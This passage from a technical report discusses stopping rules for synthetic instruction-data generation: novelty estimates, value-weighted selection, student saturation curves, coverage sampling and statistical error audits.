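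Researchers have also applied such estimates to text from language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) groups a model's answers by meaning and estimates how many meanings are missing from the sample. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much knowledge a model has not yet expressed. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimated how many useful prompt fragments their search had missed. Partway through a run, they predicted later improvements in the prompts with an error of about 5%. None of these studies used the estimate to decide when to stop generating an instruction dataset, so its value for that purpose remains theoretical.

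Pairs written in one call are not independent, because the earlier ones are in the generator's context when it writes the later ones, and this could spoil the result. Spangher and colleagues had the same problem with fragments that arrived in batches. Hajič and Moss counted how many manuscripts contained each chant rather than how many times it appeared. Similarly, a pipeline could count how many calls used each fact and estimate how many new facts the next call will add. Adding earlier questions to the prompt also breaks the independence assumption, so the count should start again when the prompt changes.

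The estimate also depends on how a judge matches pairs to facts. If the judge treats every new wording as a new fact, almost every fact appears exactly once and the source never seems exhausted. *Forking* found that the estimate was too low on natural text, although it followed the trend in novelty closely.

Invented content is a bigger danger. Suppose that 5% of the 500 examples each contain a different claim that the source doesn't support. Each of these 25 claims has appeared once, so adding them to the three real facts that have appeared once raises the estimate from 0.006 to 0.056. An almost exhausted source would then look about nine times as productive as it is. The count should therefore include only facts that the source supports.

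### Weighing new examples by their value

New content isn't always useful content. Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, propose a rule that takes account of both novelty and value when choosing synthetic examples to train a classifier. For a region of the data with importance *v*, *c* real examples and *t* synthetic ones, they model the gain from one more synthetic example as

*v* / [(*c* + *t*)(*c* + *t* + 1)]

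Importance is high where the classifier is unsure of the answer and the candidates look realistic. Suppose a region has an importance of 1 and four real examples. The first three synthetic examples would bring gains of 0.050, 0.033 and 0.024, and a fourth would bring a gain of 0.018. With a threshold of 0.02, the method would accept the first three. A region of equal importance with 20 real examples would get none, because the first would bring a gain of only 0.0024. The method sorts the gains by size and sets the threshold where they flatten out.

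On a test of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, the examples selected by Moturu and colleagues' rule raised accuracy from 93.9% to 95.4%, while the same number of randomly chosen candidates raised it to 94.9%. Moturu and colleagues had the competing selection methods add as many examples as their own rule had chosen, so the comparison tests which examples to add, but not when to stop.

For instruction data, the regions could be topics or facts. But the formula assumes diminishing gains instead of measuring them, and it can never predict harm. A threshold based on where the gains flatten also depends on the pool of candidates. Even if every candidate is nearly useless, the curve still has a flat part, so the method may accept some of them.

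### Watching the student's score

The most direct signal is whether training on more data still improves the student. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) precisely defines saturation for activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The probes detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instruction. Four generators wrote the training conversations, and each probe trained on 10 to 590 of them.

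The measure was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe's saturation point is the smallest training set size at which doubling the data would add no more than 0.01 to its AUROC, provided the same is true at every larger size.

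With detailed prompts, probes for high-stakes situations saturated at 110 to 170 examples, and probes for harmful replies saturated at 110 to 350. Instruction probes needed at least 350 examples, and two of the four were still improving at 590. These datasets are far too small to guide the training of a whole language model, but the same definition of saturation could apply to any student model.

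The saturation point is harder to use during a run, because it depends on the gains from every later doubling. With one generator, Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, the instruction probe's AUROC rose by only 0.003 between 110 and 170 examples, then by 0.061 between 170 and 350. A developer who stopped at the first flat stretch would have missed most of the total gain. Checkervarty also estimates a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01 for each measured gain, which is about as large as the threshold, so each saturation point could be off by about one tested size.

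Noise is a problem for larger student models too. On a test of 1,000 questions, a student with 60% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A rule that stops generation when gains fall below one point would need a larger test or several training runs.

Training a new student at each doubling takes less than twice as much training as the largest set alone. For example, sets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 pairs add up to 15,000. But the rule stops generation only after a doubling has failed to help, so about half of the generated dataset may be surplus.

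Requiring several flat results in a row reduces the risk of stopping too early. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) proposes such a rule for a loop in which a language model designs neural networks. Generation stops when the designs' average accuracy after brief training has risen by less than 0.5 points over three cycles and the share of good designs has stayed within its margin of error. In a 22-cycle run, the rule would have stopped generation at cycle 18 or 19, saving about 18% of the computation and finishing within one point of the final result. This is weak evidence because the rule was tested on the same run it came from.

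Checkervarty also suggests a way to estimate the required size in advance, roughly but with very little data. A developer lists the *K* kinds of conversation that the probe must handle and generates a small labelled set of each. Training the probe on one kind and testing it on the others gives an average AUROC, *T*. The mixed dataset then needs roughly 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*) times as many examples as a single kind would. This multiplier is 1 if training on one kind works perfectly for the rest, and *K* if it is no better than guessing. For instruction probes, the formula gives 3, while the measured value was about 5.

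### Predicting the next gain from a curve

A fitted curve can predict the gain from a doubling before anyone pays for it. Guo and colleagues modelled a student's accuracy with *r* answers per question as *P*∞ − *Ar*^(−α). Subtracting the accuracy at *r* from the accuracy at 2*r* gives the gain from the next doubling:

*Ar*^(−α)(1 − 2^(−α))

The ceiling *P*∞ cancels out, which helps because it is the least certain part of the curve. If *A* is 0.12 and α is 0.35, the expected gain from doubling the dataset falls below one percentage point when *r* is about 15, so a developer who wants at least one point per doubling should stop there.

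The stopping point is very sensitive to the threshold. If the developer would accept a gain of half a point per doubling, it rises from 15 answers per question to about 109, which is seven times as much data for only about 2.3 more points in total. The stopping point is also sensitive to the fit. At the original threshold, raising *A* from 0.12 to 0.15 moves it from 15 to about 28.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, going from 16 to 32 answers per question gained between 1.6 and 2.6 points in all four tests with the stronger generator, and less than one point in all four with the weaker one. With perfect forecasts, a one-point threshold would have meant continuing past 16 answers with the stronger generator and stopping there with the weaker one. Their actual forecasts were off by 0.45 points on average, so most of these decisions would probably have been right.

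Fitting a curve too early makes estimates much less reliable. Checkervarty fitted a different curve to the probes' results to estimate how many examples gave half of the total gain. For about a third of the curves, the margin of error on this estimate spanned more than a factor of ten. A curve of Guo and colleagues' type also can't predict a fall in the score. One of the instruction probes, trained on conversations that Llama-3.3-70B wrote from a general prompt, fell from an AUROC of 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590.

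### Generating too much and then selecting

A developer can also generate more examples than necessary and then choose the best subset. *Less is More* (Tavakkol, Springer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text generated by GPT-3.5, using a method called Adaptive Coverage Sampling to choose *k* examples.

1. An embedding model turns each text into numbers, and the method links any two texts whose similarity is above a threshold.
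2. It selects the text with the most links, then sets aside that text and everything linked to it.
3. It repeats this until it has *k* texts.
4. It adjusts the threshold and starts again, until the selected texts and their neighbours make up a target share of the dataset.

The paper calls this share "coverage", but the share measures coverage of the generated texts, not of a source. If the generator never wrote about a passage in the source, no selection method can recover it.

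Accuracy was highest when the target was about 70% to 90%, and slightly lower at 100%. In three language tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews, identifying relationships between people or things, and labelling names), a classifier trained on about 10% of the data matched one trained on all of it. For labelling names, a random selection of about 17% of the examples also matched the full dataset. Much of the generated data was evidently unnecessary, regardless of how the subset was chosen.

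A target below 100% helps because texts unlike any others are often mistakes, but they can also be the only examples of something rare. If a thousand questions covered the February closure of the Marlow Street baths and one covered the year they opened, the method might drop that one. Losing it would matter less for the small BERT classifiers that Tavakkol and colleagues trained than for a student model that has to learn every fact in a manual.

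Selection saves training time, but only after the developer has generated the full dataset. It may be more useful as a test on a pilot dataset. If a student trained on a tenth of the pilot performs as well as one trained on all of it, generating more of the same is unlikely to help. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) reduces the computation used in generation by checking each problem and partial solution and abandoning those that fail early. This reduces the computation per accepted example but doesn't determine how many examples the dataset needs.

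### Auditing each batch for errors

None of these rules measures faithfulness directly. The share of unsupported answers could double without triggering any of them, and a novelty rule might prolong the run because invented claims are new. Zheng and colleagues call for a "monitoring module" to determine when to stop generating, but did not build one. Rousseau and colleagues suggest watching the share of outputs that the filter rejects, since a high share may mean the generator needs more training.

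A simple stopping rule based on faithfulness needs only standard statistics. The pipeline shuffles its source documents so that every batch draws on the same mixture, then generates pairs in batches of, say, 5,000. After each batch, reviewers compare a random sample of the accepted pairs with their source passages, and generation stops if the error rate exceeds a tolerated level. The sample must come only from the latest batch, because including earlier pairs would hide a recent decline.

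The sample has to be fairly large. If the true error rate is *p* and reviewers check *n* pairs, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 200 pairs and an error rate of 5%, this is 3 percentage points either way. Comparing two batches takes more, because both results are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each batch needs a sample of about

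7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 5% to 10%, this is about 430 pairs per batch, or just over seven hours of reading at one minute per pair.

Comparing each batch with a fixed limit requires checking fewer pairs. Suppose the developer tolerates an error rate of 5%, checks 200 pairs per batch and stops if 16 or more are wrong. Each batch then has a 4.4% chance of stopping generation if the true error rate is 5%, and an 86% chance if it is 10%.

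However, the rule is more likely to stop a long run by mistake. If the error rate stays at 5% for 20 batches, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 60%. The table shows two ways to reduce this probability.

| Rule, with 200 pairs checked per batch | False alarm within 20 batches at a 5% error rate | Detects a lasting rise to 10% in the first batch | Detects it within two batches |
|---|---|---|---|
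| Stop at 16 errors | 60% | 86% | 98% |
| Stop at 20 errors | 5% | 53% | 78% |
| Stop after two batches in a row with 16 errors or more | 4% | Not possible | 73% |

Either change makes false alarms rare but slows the response. A sensible compromise is to pause at 16 errors and check another 200 pairs from the same batch before deciding. These figures come from probability theory and don't account for disagreement among reviewers, which a real audit would have to handle.

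A judge model could check many more pairs, but its mistakes make differences between batches harder to detect. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of faithful pairs and misses 20% of unfaithful ones. A rise in the true error rate from 5% to 10% would then look like a rise from 8.75% to 12.5%, and detecting it would take about 1,050 pairs per batch instead of 430. A model can check that many, but people should still check some of the same pairs in every batch, in case the judge becomes less accurate as the questions change.

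Choosing the tolerated error rate is harder than measuring it. A fixed limit can be too lenient late in a run, when correct pairs add little to offset the harm from wrong ones. In the example with 100 facts, suppose that 5% of examples are unfaithful throughout. After 100 examples, the generator produces about one unfaithful example for every seven new facts. After 500, it produces more than eight unfaithful examples for each new fact. Because the error rate is constant, the audit would not stop the run, even though the harm from continuing would clearly outweigh the benefit. A developer should therefore use the audit together with an estimate of new content.

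### Changing the pipeline instead

Once more data from the same source, prompt and generator is no longer worthwhile, changing one of them may still help. When Zheng and colleagues replaced TableDreamer's Llama generator with GPT-4o, the student's average score rose by 4.67 points at the same dataset size, about six times the gain from nearly doubling the Llama data. Better selection also helped more than a larger dataset. When they picked the tasks for each new round at random, instead of picking those the student did badly on, the score at 27,000 examples was 3.3 points lower.

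GPT-4o was more expensive, so the comparison doesn't show which option gave the most improvement for the money. It also doesn't show that a stronger generator is always better, since a model's own benchmark scores did not predict how well it generated data in AgoraBench.

Improving the prompt may be the easiest change. In Checkervarty's tests, the general prompt described only what the probe should detect. Adding a description of the kinds of conversation the probe would be used on raised the instruction probes' AUROC at 590 examples by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators. With Llama-3.3-70B, 80 examples from the detailed prompt gave an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.712 for 590 examples from the general prompt. To write the detailed prompt, the developer needs to know what those conversations will be like.

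New source material helps most when the old source has run out of facts. In the coverage example, the 501st example from the same document would add 0.006 new facts on average, while the first example from a similar new document would add 2.9. It also makes sense to apply novelty rules to each document separately, because a short document may have no new facts left while a long one still has some, and an average over both would hide the difference. The pipeline could send each new call to the document estimated to yield the most new facts. Guo and colleagues found that, on their larger source, new questions worked better than more answers to old ones, which also supports adding material before repeating it.

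Someone has to find and clean any new material, and a generator that was accurate on the old documents may be much less accurate on the new ones. The first batch from a new source therefore needs its own audit.

These signals can help the developer choose what to change. If repeats are rising but errors are not, the source or the prompt is probably too narrow. If errors are rising, they should first look for something that changed during the run, such as a larger request per call or a filter that removes more repeats. If the pairs are still new and accurate but the student has stopped improving, the test may not cover the new content, or the student may have reached its limit.

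A developer can use a small trial to decide whether to continue, change the method or stop. For example, the developer could generate 1,000 more pairs with the existing pipeline, 1,000 from new documents and 1,000 with a different generator. The developer then adds each set to a separate copy of the current dataset and trains a separate student model on each copy for the same number of steps. Adding 1,000 pairs to a very large dataset would probably make too little difference to measure, so larger datasets need larger trial sets. If none of the options improves the student enough to justify its cost, the developer should stop generating.
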